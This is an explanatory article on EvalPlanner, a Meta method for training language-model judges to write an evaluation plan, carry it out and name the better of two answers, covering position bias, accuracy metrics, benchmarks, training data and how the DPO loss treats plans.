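# EvalPlanner and plan-then-execute evaluation by judge models

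## Judge models, their errors and the idea of planning first

EvalPlanner is a method for training a language model to judge the answers of other language models. Saha, Li and colleagues at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, introduced it in January 2025 in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* and revised the paper that July. An EvalPlanner judge writes a plan for checking answers to the given instruction, applies the plan to the actual answers, and then names the better one. A judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason, so an assessment of this method needs to establish both whether it makes verdicts more accurate and whether it gives them better grounds.

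### What judge models are for

A judge model is a language model that evaluates the answers of other models. Developers use judges to score systems on benchmarks whose questions have no single checkable answer, to supply rewards during training, and to choose which of several drafted answers a system returns. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes all three uses. Errors probably matter most in training, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

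Judge models are attractive because human evaluation is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of the practice, found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. Tan and colleagues object that agreement with human preferences is the wrong standard for hard problems. Crowd workers with limited time cannot reliably check a proof or a piece of code, and they may favour the answer that looks more plausible or is longer.

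EvalPlanner judges answers in pairs. The judge receives an instruction *x* and two answers, *a* and *b*, and produces a verdict *y* naming the better one. Judge models can also grade one answer at a time, which avoids comparing every answer with every other but can miss small differences between two good answers. Most judges now write out a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before the verdict. This reasoning can change the verdict because a language model generates each piece of text based on everything before it.

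Zheng and colleagues gave early evidence of how much a judge's error rate can change with its prompt. They had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 3 when the prompt supplied a reference answer. The sample is tiny, but GPT-4 failed even on elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. Ignorance of the mathematics therefore cannot fully explain the errors, and the answers it was grading had misled it.

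### Position bias and two ways of counting accuracy

Judge models have several known biases. Some judges favour longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that the longer of two news summaries won 74% of decided comparisons, and 57% when both had the same length budget. Formatting can also affect judgments. Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, matters most for interpreting accuracy figures.

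To test a judge for position bias, researchers show it the same pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and check whether it picks the same answer both times. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tried this on pairs of similar answers, and GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of them, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Newer judges are still inconsistent. When Zarei and colleagues forced four of them to choose between closely matched summaries, the verdict flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the source article. The favoured slot was sometimes the first and sometimes the last, which makes the bias hard to correct with a fixed adjustment.

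In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) report similar rates for four small open models. On pairs whose correct answer is known, between 31.5% and 50.4% of verdicts changed when the order of the answers was swapped. As a control, they ran 100 pairs twice in the same order, and no verdict changed. Swapping the answers in those pairs changed between 19 and 47 verdicts.

In contrast, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reported negligible position bias in five models, at 0.04 or less on a scale from −1 to 1. But the test used pairs of identical answers and allowed the judge to declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues had already noticed that their judges returned ties on identical answers, yet the same judges often changed their verdicts when the order of two similar answers was swapped. Soumik's finding is therefore compatible with considerable position bias when the answers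 differ.

If a judge must choose the better of two responses and its verdict changes when the responses swap places, it must be wrong in one of the two orders. Researchers therefore report accuracy in two ways. Single-order accuracy is the share of pairs judged correctly when each pair appears once, in one order. Position-consistent accuracy is the share judged correctly in both orders.

Take an invented judge and ten pairs, each with one correct answer.

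| Pairs | Verdict with *a* first | Verdict with *b* first | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | yes |
| 6 and 7 | right | wrong | no |
| 8 and 9 | wrong | right | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | no |
| Total right | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Testing this judge in a single order gives an accuracy of 70%, whichever order is used, but its position-consistent accuracy is 50%. In general, if *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the accuracies in the two orders and *f* is the share of pairs on which the verdict flips, position-consistent accuracy is (*s*₁ + *s*₂ − *f*) / 2, provided that every output contains a usable verdict. Here the verdict flips on 40% of pairs, which gives (70 + 70 − 40) / 2 = 50.

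A judge that guesses at random each time is right 50% of the time in a single order, but right in both orders only 25% of the time. A judge that always picks the first answer is never right in both orders. A position-consistent score of 50% is therefore well above guessing.

Real judges' scores can differ as sharply as those of the invented one. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later project from Meta, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the JudgeBench pairs. The model scored 67.4% with the responses in one order and 42.3% with them reversed, and it was right in both orders on 32.3% of pairs. Similar scores in the two orders don't show that a judge is consistent. On another test set, the same model scored 54.7% and 54.1% but was right in both orders on only 30.2% of pairs.

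Consistent answers can also be wrong. When the judges tested by Shaik and colleagues answered consistently on a pair, they were correct only 60% to 69% of the time.

### The five test sets

Most of the evidence on EvalPlanner comes from five collections of answer pairs.

- RewardBench: Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, matched a better with a worse answer for each of nearly 3,000 prompts in ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.
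- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations): Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used people's votes between two chatbots' answers for the Preference part, and for the Correctness part they used right and wrong answers to questions that a program can check.
- RM-Bench: Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, set correct answers against answers with a subtle error, such as "entanglement" for "superposition" in an account of Schrödinger's cat, and varied length and formatting so that the wrong answer is sometimes the better presented.
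- JudgeBench: Tan and colleagues assembled 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each holding one correct and one incorrect answer that GPT-4o had given to the same question.
- FollowBenchEval: Saha and colleagues made 205 pairs from *FollowBench* (2023), whose instructions carry one to five added constraints, by matching an answer that satisfies every constraint with one that does not.

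Saha and colleagues report single-order accuracy on RewardBench, PPE and RM-Bench, and position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval. A score in the nineties on RewardBench and one in the fifties on JudgeBench therefore differ partly because the metrics differ, aside from any difference in the difficulty of the pairs.

RewardBench also needs some caution because Frick and colleagues found that, among the strongest reward models (models that score answers to guide training), those with higher scores tended to give worse results when used to train another model. The PPE Preference part is limited because people disagree about which answer they like, so no judge can match all of them. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for agreement with some older sets of human preferences at 60% to 70%.

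### How judges learn

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs. For a judge model, each example is a whole evaluation, including both the reasoning and the verdict. SFT teaches the form of an evaluation well, but it doesn't include examples of bad evaluations to avoid.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs, which are two outputs for the same input with one marked better. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. The outputs can be two answers to a user's instruction or two evaluations written by a judge, and EvalPlanner's training data contain both kinds of pair. EvalPlanner's training starts from an existing model, called the seed model, and applies SFT and then DPO.

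In online reinforcement learning, a model produces new outputs as it learns, a rule or another model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 this way on the same underlying answer pairs as EvalPlanner, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. They also tried a stricter rule that gave the reward only if the verdict was correct with the two answers in both orders. With this rule, their smaller judge's single-order accuracy on PPE Correctness fell from 59.2% to 58.4%, but its position-consistent accuracy rose from 39.1% to 43.9%.

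### The case for planning first, and its rival

Saha and colleagues started from the problem that the standard judging prompt uses the same criteria for every task. Their version, adapted from Zheng and colleagues, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. These criteria are reasonable for an essay but nearly useless for a mathematics problem, where the judge needs to check whether each step holds. Many developers have written separate prompts for each domain, but users bring judges far more kinds of task than anyone can write prompts for.

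Training might remove the need for such prompts, but there are few good evaluations to learn from, because people record which answer they prefer and rarely write down their reasoning. Earlier developers filled the gap with their own designs, such as having the judge produce a list of criteria or a set of verification questions. Saha and colleagues also fault these designs for mixing deciding what to check with checking it. A judge that chooses its criteria while looking at the answers can choose ones that suit the answer it already favours.

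The EvalPlanner paper hypothesizes that an effective chain of thought for evaluation has three components: an evaluation plan, the execution of that plan, and the final verdict. The judge should work out from the instruction what a good answer requires before it looks at the answers. There is some reason to expect this to help. When GPT-4 misjudged answers to easy mathematics problems, it seems to have let those answers guide its judgment. A plan made beforehand, perhaps including a worked solution, gives the judge a standard to check the answers against.

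A plan can repair only some errors, however. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judge models compare answers overall and on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and correctness. With two judges excluded for severe position bias, pairs of judges that chose different overall winners still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of single qualities. Much of their disagreement came from how heavily they weighted each quality, which a plan that only lists criteria does not settle. On factual accuracy, agreement between these pairs fell to 64.2%, and to fix that kind of error a judge must check the facts correctly as well as know what to check.

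The rival hypothesis is that any extra reasoning would help a judge as much as planning does. A judge that writes a plan produces more text before its verdict and therefore does more computation. Zheng and colleagues cut GPT-4's grading failures by more than half simply by asking it to reason step by step. J1's default prompt likewise asks the judge to think without prescribing a separate plan, yet Whitehouse and colleagues observed that the trained judges outlined criteria, wrote their own reference answers and rechecked whether the responses were correct.

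Under both hypotheses, a judge with a plan should beat a judge that gives a bare verdict, so comparing those two cannot show which hypothesis is right. A better test compares a planning judge with one that reasons freely at similar length, both trained from the same seed model on the same data. If planning matters in itself, the planning judge should still score higher. J1's behavior complicates even this test, because a judge that reasons freely may write something close to a plan. Equal scores could then mean either that planning was unnecessary or that both judges had planned.

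## How EvalPlanner writes a plan, carries it out and gives a verdict

Saha and colleagues express the idea of planning first as a formula for the probability of a verdict. For an instruction *x* and answers *a* and *b*, a judge that writes a plan *z* and an execution *e* reaches the verdict *y* with probability

*p*(*y* | *x*, *a*, *b*) = Σ_z Σ_e *p*(*y* | *e*, *z*, *x*, *a*, *b*) · *p*(*e* | *z*, *x*, *a*, *b*) · *p*(*z* | *x*)

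The formula is easiest to read from right to left, which is the order in which the judge writes.

- *p*(*z* | *x*) is the probability that the judge writes plan *z*, given the instruction alone.
- *p*(*e* | *z*, *x*, *a*, *b*) is the probability that it writes execution *e*, given the plan, the instruction and both answers.
- *p*(*y* | *e*, *z*, *x*, *a*, *b*) is the probability that it names *y* as the better answer, given all the earlier text.

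Multiplying the three gives the probability of reaching a verdict through one particular plan and execution. Many plans and executions can lead to the same verdict, so the formula adds up the products for all of them. Saha and colleagues call the plan and the execution latent variables because the data do not contain them.

Take an invented judge with three possible plans for some instruction. The third column below already combines all the executions of each plan.

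| Plan | Probability of writing it | Probability of then choosing *a* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.59 |

Overall, this judge chooses *a* with probability 0.59, even though its most common plan usually leads to *b*.

In general, the plan could depend on everything the judge receives, and the last factor would be *p*(*z* | *x*, *a*, *b*). Saha and colleagues leave out the answers *a* and *b*, which is the formula's only substantive assumption. If it holds, the judge writes the same plans with the same frequencies whichever answers it compares and whichever comes first, so position bias could arise only during the execution or the verdict.

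### The planning prompt and the execution prompt

To produce their first training examples, Saha and colleagues prompt the seed model in two separate steps that match the formula.

The planning prompt contains the user's instruction but no answers. The model must write a plan to guide a later evaluation of AI assistants' responses, and it may include a step-by-step reference answer "whenever appropriate". The prompt lists no criteria and requires no structure beyond markers for the start and end of the plan. Saha and colleagues left the structure open because a hand-designed one would carry its designers' biases.

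The planning prompt also doesn't mention that the judge must choose between two answers, which may explain why some of EvalPlanner's plans are better suited to grading a single answer than to comparing two. In one published example, the user asks for a discriminatory joke about people with disabilities. The plan lists respect, empathy and compliance with ethical guidelines as criteria, sets out a scale from 1 to 5, gives a polite refusal as the reference answer, and includes a step for sending feedback to the assistant's developers. This plan easily separates an answer that tells the joke from one that refuses, but if both answers refuse politely, both could earn a 5 and the judge would need some other reason to prefer one.

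The execution prompt contains the instruction, both answers and one of the plans. It tells the model to follow the plan step by step, to "only stick to the given plan", and to explain how each step applies to the two answers without repeating the plan. It also warns against favouring an answer for its position, its length or the name of the assistant. The model must finish by naming A or B and cannot declare a tie.

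Saha and colleagues give two reasons for this separation. They hope it will make the execution follow the plan, and it lets them sample several executions of the same plan, which they use to build the training data. But the prompt can't guarantee that the model will follow the plan. The model sees both answers during execution, so it could form an overall impression and then write explanations that fit. The model also isn't told that it may correct the plan, so if it follows its instructions, it will apply any mistake in the plan to both answers.

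### The French pub

The main worked example in the EvalPlanner paper contains such a mistake. The instruction gives a short text about a French pub called The Phoenix, which has a low customer rating, is child friendly, costs more than 30 dollars and stands by the river near the Crowne Plaza Hotel. The user wants two attributes from this text, *name* and *eatType*, with each value in square brackets after its attribute and nothing else in the answer.

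Answer A gives the name as The Phoenix and the eatType as pub, then adds a location and a price range. Answer B gives only the same name and eatType.

The judge's plan has three steps:

1. Check that the answer provides the attributes *name* and *eatType*.
2. Check that their values match the text.
3. Check for extra or missing information.

The plan then gives a reference answer with the name The Phoenix, the eatType "French pub" and no other attributes.

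In the execution, the judge first notes that A gives four attributes where the user requested two, while B gives the right two. At the second step, it accepts the name in both answers but faults both for writing "pub" without "French". At the third step, it faults A again for the location and the price range, and finds nothing extra in B. It concludes that both answers have inaccuracies but B is better because it provides only what the user requested. The execution ends by naming B, and the separate verdict after it repeats the letter.

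The verdict is right, but the second step almost certainly relies on a wrong standard. The task closely resembles a group of tasks in *FollowBench*, the source of Saha and colleagues' own test set. In those tasks, models extract attributes from restaurant descriptions and are scored by exact match. The descriptions come from a collection that Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, built for the opposite task, turning attributes into sentences. In their scheme, eatType takes values such as "restaurant" and "pub", while "French" belongs to a separate attribute called *food*. For example, a French restaurant called Loch Fyne has "restaurant" as its eatType and "French" as its food. By this scheme both answers had the eatType right, and an exact-match test would reject the judge's own reference answer.

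The instruction doesn't list the values that eatType can take, so a person who had never seen the dataset might also write "French pub". But the judge presents its guess as the correct value in the plan, then treats a different value as an error when it carries out the plan.

This mistake did not affect the verdict because it counted equally against both answers. A's extra attributes decided the verdict, and the judge noticed them at the first step and again at the third. If A had instead given only the two attributes but had written "French pub" for the eatType, the answers would have differed only in that value, and a judge following this plan would have chosen A, the wrong answer. A false standard changes the verdict only when the two answers differ on the point it concerns, so a judge can have high accuracy even if many of its plans are faulty.

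The example can't show that the reference answer caused the mistake. At the second step, the judge cites the original text to justify its criticism, and that text does describe the pub as French, so the judge might have made the same criticism without a reference answer. A test would be to give the same judge the same answers with a corrected reference answer and see whether the criticism disappeared.

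### A plan for a coding task

A longer plan in the paper concerns a request for a Python function that takes a string containing several groups of parentheses and returns a list with each group as a separate string. The groups are balanced, meaning every opening parenthesis has a closing one, and the function should ignore spaces. For the input `( ) (( )) (( )( ))`, it should return `()`, `(())` and `(()())`.

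EvalPlanner's plan has six steps for the judge: check the function's name and types, run it on the user's example, run it on five more inputs, check how it handles invalid input, assess the code's quality, and try some edge cases. This is far more specific than a general request to consider accuracy and helpfulness. The five extra inputs include an empty string, and the plan gives the correct expected output for each.

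But the judge has no Python interpreter, so when the plan calls for running the function, it can only read the code and predict the output. For a short function and a short input, a capable model can often do this correctly by following the variables through the loop. A wrong prediction, though, would look just like a real test result to someone reading the execution.

The plan also contains four tests that the instruction doesn't support. For the inputs `(()) (`, `(()))`, `(` and `)`, all of them unbalanced, it expects the function to raise an error. The problem comes from HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems with automatic tests, and the official solution raises no errors at all. As the copy hosted by Hugging Face and the fuller listing in *Explain-then-Translate* (2023) show, it goes through the string and keeps a count of how many parentheses are open. It adds each parenthesis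 to the current group, and whenever the count returns to zero it saves the group and starts a new one. Following that code by hand on the four unbalanced inputs gives these results:

| Input | Result the plan expects | Result of the official solution |
|---|---|---|
| `(()) (` | error | a list containing `(())` |
| `(()))` | error | a list containing `(())` |
| `(` | error | an empty list |
| `)` | error | an empty list |

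The official solution therefore fails two of the plan's six steps.

These checks are defensible up to a point. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) uses this same problem as an example of an ambiguous task, and one question it raises is how the function should handle unbalanced groups. A programmer might well choose to raise an error, but if the instruction doesn't specify this, returning a list is just as acceptable, and the plan should not count it as a fault.

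Whether these checks affect the verdict again depends on how the two answers differ. Lambert and colleagues explain that each coding pair in RewardBench contains a working solution and a buggy one, with 164 prompts for each programming language. A buggy version of the official solution could fail to empty the current group after saving it. For the input `() ()`, it would return `()` and `()()`, because the first group would still be there when the second one ended. Another version could have the same bug but also raise errors for unbalanced input. The plan contains ten test inputs if we include the user's example and count the empty string as balanced.

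| Function | Passes on 6 balanced inputs | Passes on 4 unbalanced inputs | Total out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official solution | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Version with the bug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Version with the bug and added errors | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The official solution easily beats the version that only has the bug, because the unsupported checks count against both functions alike. It beats the version with added errors by a single test. If the judge counts steps instead of tests, those two functions tie at two testing steps each, and the verdict could depend on the quality of the comments. A function that fails on the user's own example should clearly lose, but the plan gives no weights, so the judge has to decide during execution that returning correct groups for valid input matters more than raising errors for invalid input.

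Later work has removed the need to simulate the tests. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) place EvalPlanner among judges that reason only in natural language. They train a judge called TIR-Judge to use a Python interpreter. TIR-Judge writes some reasoning and code, receives the code's actual output, and continues from there. It earns the full training reward only if its verdict is correct, its output has the right format, and its code runs without errors in at most three calls. On safety and general helpfulness questions, the format rule also requires it not to use the interpreter, since running code would rarely help.

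In pairwise comparisons, TIR-Judge beat strong judges that reason only in text by up to 7.7%. That margin doesn't isolate the benefit of the interpreter, because TIR-Judge also differed from those judges in its training data and training method. An interpreter would solve only one of the two problems with the parentheses plan. It would reliably show that the official solution returns an empty list for `(`, but that result would still count as a failure under the plan.

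### The trained judge works in one pass

Saha and colleagues use the two prompts only to create training examples. They train and test the judge itself with the standard judging prompt, which contains the instruction and both answers from the start. The judge then writes its plan, execution and verdict as one continuous text.

This prompt doesn't mention a plan. Its instructions are to begin by comparing the two answers and to give a short explanation, and it still lists the same general criteria for every task. The trained judge writes a plan anyway because it learned to from its training examples. Since EvalPlanner and the untrained models receive the same standard prompt, a difference in their scores cannot come from a better prompt.

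It also means that the finished judge's design doesn't guarantee the formula's assumption. Both answers come before the plan and can influence it, so the probability of a plan is now *p*(*z* | *x*, *a*, *b*). This equals *p*(*z* | *x*) only if the model has learned to ignore the answers while planning.

The first round of training could teach the judge to fit its plan to the answers. In many of the training examples, the plan comes after two answers, though the seed model wrote it from the instruction alone. But Saha and colleagues fine-tune the judge only on evaluations that reach the correct verdict, which changes how often each plan appears with a given pair of answers. Suppose the seed model writes two plans for an instruction equally often. For one pair of answers, executing the first plan gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, and executing the second does so 40% of the time. The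 first plan will then appear about twice as often as the second among the correct evaluations of that pair. For another pair, the proportions could be reversed. A model trained on enough such examples could learn to choose its plan according to the answers.

That might make the verdicts more accurate, since the judge would learn to plan checks that expose the difference between these two answers. But it could also plan checks that favour an answer it already prefers, which is the risk that motivated the separation.

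In the second round, Saha and colleagues drop the planning prompt. The partly trained judge writes complete evaluations, and they extract the plans and sample new executions for each one. This round covers about 17,000 of the 22,000 training pairs, so most of the training data uses plans written by a judge that had both answers in its prompt.

The published examples are too few to show how much the answers influence the plans in practice. In the French pub example, the third step of the plan is to check for extra attributes, and answer A is wrong because it includes them. The judge could have taken this check from the instruction, which requests two attributes and nothing else, or from answer A. The same plan also contains a small sign of independence from the answers, because the judge wrote "French pub" as the eatType in its reference answer even though both answers gave "pub".

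To test directly whether plans depend on the answers, a developer could keep the instruction fixed, replace the answers or swap their order, and measure whether the plans change. Alternatively, the developer could guarantee that the plan doesn't depend on the answers by calling the model twice, first with the instruction alone and then with the finished plan and the two answers. This requires an extra call, but the developer could reuse the plan for every pair of answers to the same instruction, and for both orders of each pair. Separate experiments would be needed to show whether plans are better when the model writes them without seeing the answers.

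The formula also adds up the results of all possible plans and executions, but the finished judge writes only one of each. Saha and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, so the model always continues with the most probable token (a word or part of a word). If the invented judge from the start of this section always wrote its most common plan, it would usually choose *b*, although *a* is more probable across all its plans. A developer could approximate the sum by sampling many evaluations and taking the majority verdict, but this would take many times the computation. Because the judge writes only one plan, a faulty plan can decide the verdict. The plan, the execution and the verdict must also all fit within 2,048 tokens, so a long plan leaves less room for checking the answers.

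## How EvalPlanner is trained and what the training objective rewards

The trained judge writes only one plan for each comparison, so training should ideally improve its plans as well as its verdicts. The training data are pairs of answers with one marked as better. They include no grades for plans, so the judge can learn about planning only from whether its verdicts match those marks.

### Answer pairs without human labels

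Saha and colleagues train EvalPlanner on 21,729 answer pairs. Of these, 17,588 are responses to instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 4,141 are solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. How each answer was produced, rather than a human comparison, determines whether it counts as the better or the worse one.

The WildChat pairs come from an earlier Meta project, *Self-Taught Evaluators*, in which Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used Mixtral, an open language model, to sort WildChat instructions by category. They kept 20,582 that it labelled as reasoning, since they expected these to be hard. Mixtral's normal answer to each instruction became the better answer in the pair. To produce the worse one, Mixtral wrote a modified instruction that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and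 answered that instead. For example, if a user asked for three arguments in favour of a four-day working week, the modified instruction might ask for three ways to introduce one, and a good answer to that would be a bad answer to the original request.

Under this design, a judge gains little by favoring polished answers, because Mixtral is prompted to write a high-quality answer to the modified instruction too. But the worse answer usually fails by addressing the wrong question, which a judge can often detect without checking any facts or calculations. Some labels are probably also wrong, because Mixtral may make a mistake in its answer to the original instruction, or the modified instruction may be so close to the original that both answers would satisfy the user.

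For the MATH pairs, Mixtral generates several solutions to each problem. A solution that reaches the known result becomes the better answer, and one that reaches a different result becomes the worse one. These labels are more reliable, and predicting them usually requires the judge to solve the problem or find an error. But the labels depend only on the final result, so a solution that reaches it through faulty steps still counts as the better answer.

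The constructed labels work reasonably well. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on their WildChat pairs alone, and its RewardBench score rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five rounds. The same model reached 85.6% when they trained it on HelpSteer2, a data set with human ratings. Saha and colleagues found that their two sources strengthen different skills. A judge trained on 2,500 MATH problems did better on RewardBench's reasoning pairs (93.4% against 89.3%), while one trained on 2,500 WildChat instructions did better on the harder chat pairs (82.9% against 79.8%).

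### Forty evaluations of each answer pair

For each answer pair, Saha and colleagues sample five plans and eight executions of each plan, four with the answers in one order and four with them reversed. This gives 40 evaluation traces per pair, each consisting of a plan, an execution and a verdict, and about 870,000 traces over the whole training set. They sample at a temperature of 0.8, so repeated attempts at the same task differ.

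A trace counts as correct if its verdict matches the label, regardless of its plan or reasoning. The evaluation of the French pub answers would count as correct, despite its mistaken standard for the eatType.

The next step is to arrange the traces into preference pairs for DPO. For the traces in which the judge sees *a* first, Saha and colleagues define the set of pairs as

*D*(*a*, *b*) = ⋃_z { (*x*, *a*, *b*) → (*z*, *e*ᶜ, *y*ᶜ); (*x*, *a*, *b*) → (*z*, *e*ʳ, *y*ʳ) | *e*ᶜ, *e*ʳ ∈ *E*(*a*, *b*) }

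Here *E*(*a*, *b*) is the set of executions sampled with the answers in the order *a*, *b*, and the superscripts stand for "chosen" and "rejected". For each plan *z*, the formula pairs every execution that led to the correct verdict with every execution that led to the wrong one. The two traces in a preference pair therefore share the instruction, the order of the answers and the plan, and differ only in the execution and the verdict. Saha and colleagues build a second set of pairs in the same way for the reverse order.

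The number of preference pairs depends on how often a plan leads to the right verdict. If each of the four executions in one order is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, there are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to pick one execution as chosen and another as rejected. Each gives a valid pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), because the first must be correct and the second incorrect. A plan thus yields 12*p*(1 − *p*) pairs on average in each order.

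| Success rate of the plan | Average number of pairs per order | Chance of no pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 12.5% |
| 70% | 2.52 | 24.8% |
| 90% | 1.08 | 65.6% |
| 99% | 0.12 | 96.1% |

DPO therefore trains mostly on cases where the judge reaches different verdicts under the same plan. If all four executions agree, they yield no pairs, whether their verdict is right or wrong. This protects the judge from some bad labels, because when every execution disagrees with a wrong label, they all count as failures and the example drops out. But the judge's own consistent errors drop out in the same way, so DPO cannot correct them directly.

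The rule also limits what DPO can do about position bias. Saha and colleagues include both orders of the answers to make the judge consistent. But if a judge always picks the first answer under some plan, all four of its executions are correct in one order and wrong in the other, so neither order yields a preference pair. DPO can therefore work directly on position bias only where the bias doesn't decide every verdict.

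### Two rounds of training

Training has three steps, with the first two using the same instructions.

1. Saha and colleagues take 5,000 instructions, half from each source, and sample traces from the seed model. For each instruction they pick one correct trace at random and fine-tune the seed model on it. This SFT step teaches the model to write a plan, an execution and a verdict in that order.
2. They continue from the fine-tuned model with DPO on the preference pairs from these 5,000 instructions.
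3. The resulting model writes new plans and executions for the remaining instructions, almost 17,000 of them. A second round of DPO continues from that model on the new preference pairs.

Training runs for at most 1,000 steps per model. Saha and colleagues save a copy of the model every 100 steps and choose which one to keep using 300 held-out answer pairs, each presented in both orders.

The EvalPlanner paper tests whether the second round helps by comparing three versions of this recipe on RewardBench. All three start from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 84.0% before this training.

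| Rounds of DPO | Answer pairs | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5,000 | 92.3% |
| One | 22,000 | 92.5% |
| Two | 5,000, then 17,000 | 93.9% |

The first 5,000 answer pairs account for most of the improvement. Using all 22,000 in a single round adds only 0.2 points, which is well within the noise because a score around 93% on RewardBench's nearly 3,000 pairs has a standard error of roughly half a point. Using the same answer pairs in two rounds instead of one adds 1.4 points. That is more likely to be a real gain, although Saha and colleagues give only one score for each version.

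*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* credits the gain from the second round to training on new examples with traces from an updated model. That is plausible, because an improved judge no longer makes many of its old mistakes, and new traces include the ones it still makes. But the two-round judge could also train for up to twice as many DPO steps, the share of WildChat data rose from half in the first round to about 90% in the second, and the model wrote its second-round plans with both answers in view. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences, so the higher score doesn't show that the plans improved.

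### The plan cancels out of the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define a loss that compares the model in training with a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before DPO began. Write *t*ᶜ for the chosen trace and *t*ʳ for the rejected one. For a single preference pair, the loss is

*L* = −log σ( β [ *R*(*t*ᶜ) − *R*(*t*ʳ) ] )

where *R*(*t*) = log [ π(*t* | *x*, *a*, *b*) / π_ref(*t* | *x*, *a*, *b*) ]

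Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model, respectively, assign to a trace. *R*(*t*) is positive if training has made the trace more probable and negative if less probable. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls as *R*(*t*ᶜ) − *R*(*t*ʳ) grows, so minimizing the loss increases this difference.

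A trace's probability is again the plan's probability times that of everything after it, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

*R*(*t*) = *R*(*z*) + *R*(*e*, *y* | *z*)

In EvalPlanner's published construction, both traces contain the same plan, so the gap becomes

*R*(*t*ᶜ) − *R*(*t*ʳ) = [ *R*(*z*) + *R*(*e*ᶜ, *y*ᶜ | *z*) ] − [ *R*(*z*) + *R*(*e*ʳ, *y*ʳ | *z*) ]

= *R*(*e*ᶜ, *y*ᶜ | *z*) − *R*(*e*ʳ, *y*ʳ | *z*)

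The term for the plan, *R*(*z*), has cancelled out. Suppose *R* is 2 for the correct execution and verdict and −1 for the incorrect ones. If training has made the plan more probable, with *R*(*z*) = 3, the whole traces have values of 5 and 2. If training has made the plan far less probable, with *R*(*z*) = −20, the values are −18 and −21. The gap is 3 in both cases, so the loss is the same.

DPO therefore gives the plan's tokens no direct gradient, so it does not train the model to make that plan more or less likely. This follows from the published formulas for any β and any reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO gives more weight to preference pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, but this weight applies equally to both traces, so the plan's tokens still get no direct gradient.

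The cancellation depends on the plan coming first, so that the two texts in an EvalPlanner pair are identical until the plan is complete. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, studied DPO on pairs of almost identical structured records and argue that DPO spreads its updates over formatting tokens that hardly matter. In such pairs, much of the shared text can come after a difference. A token's probability depends on all the text before it, so a shared token that follows a difference can have different probabilities in the two records, and its terms need not cancel.

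*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) offers a closer parallel, using pairs of reasoning traces that start the same way and then diverge. It removes the shared beginning from the DPO loss to focus training on the parts that differ. This should change nothing with the standard loss, because the shared terms cancel. It could matter for variants of the loss, and two common variants would also give EvalPlanner's plans a direct gradient.

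One variant of DPO divides *R*(*t*) by the length of the trace, so the plan's term no longer cancels if the two traces have different lengths. The other adds an SFT term that raises the probability of the chosen trace, including its plan. Saha and colleagues trained with fairseq2, a Meta software library, and both options are off by default according to its *Preference Optimization* guide. Their list of training settings mentions neither option, which suggests that they kept these defaults. They didn't keep every setting from the guide's example, since their DPO learning rate is a hundredth of the one given there.

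Neither dividing by length nor adding an SFT term would reliably favour good plans. Dividing by length would lower a plan's probability whenever the correct trace was longer and raise it whenever the correct trace was shorter. The SFT term would reinforce a plan once for every preference pair that contains it. A plan that succeeds half the time appears in about three pairs per order, and one that succeeds 90% of the time appears in about one, so the less reliable plan would be reinforced more.

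### How training can still change the plans

The initial SFT step does train plans directly. It has no rejected trace whose plan could cancel out the chosen one, so it raises the probability of the whole example, including the plan. Plans that work well are more likely to be selected as examples.

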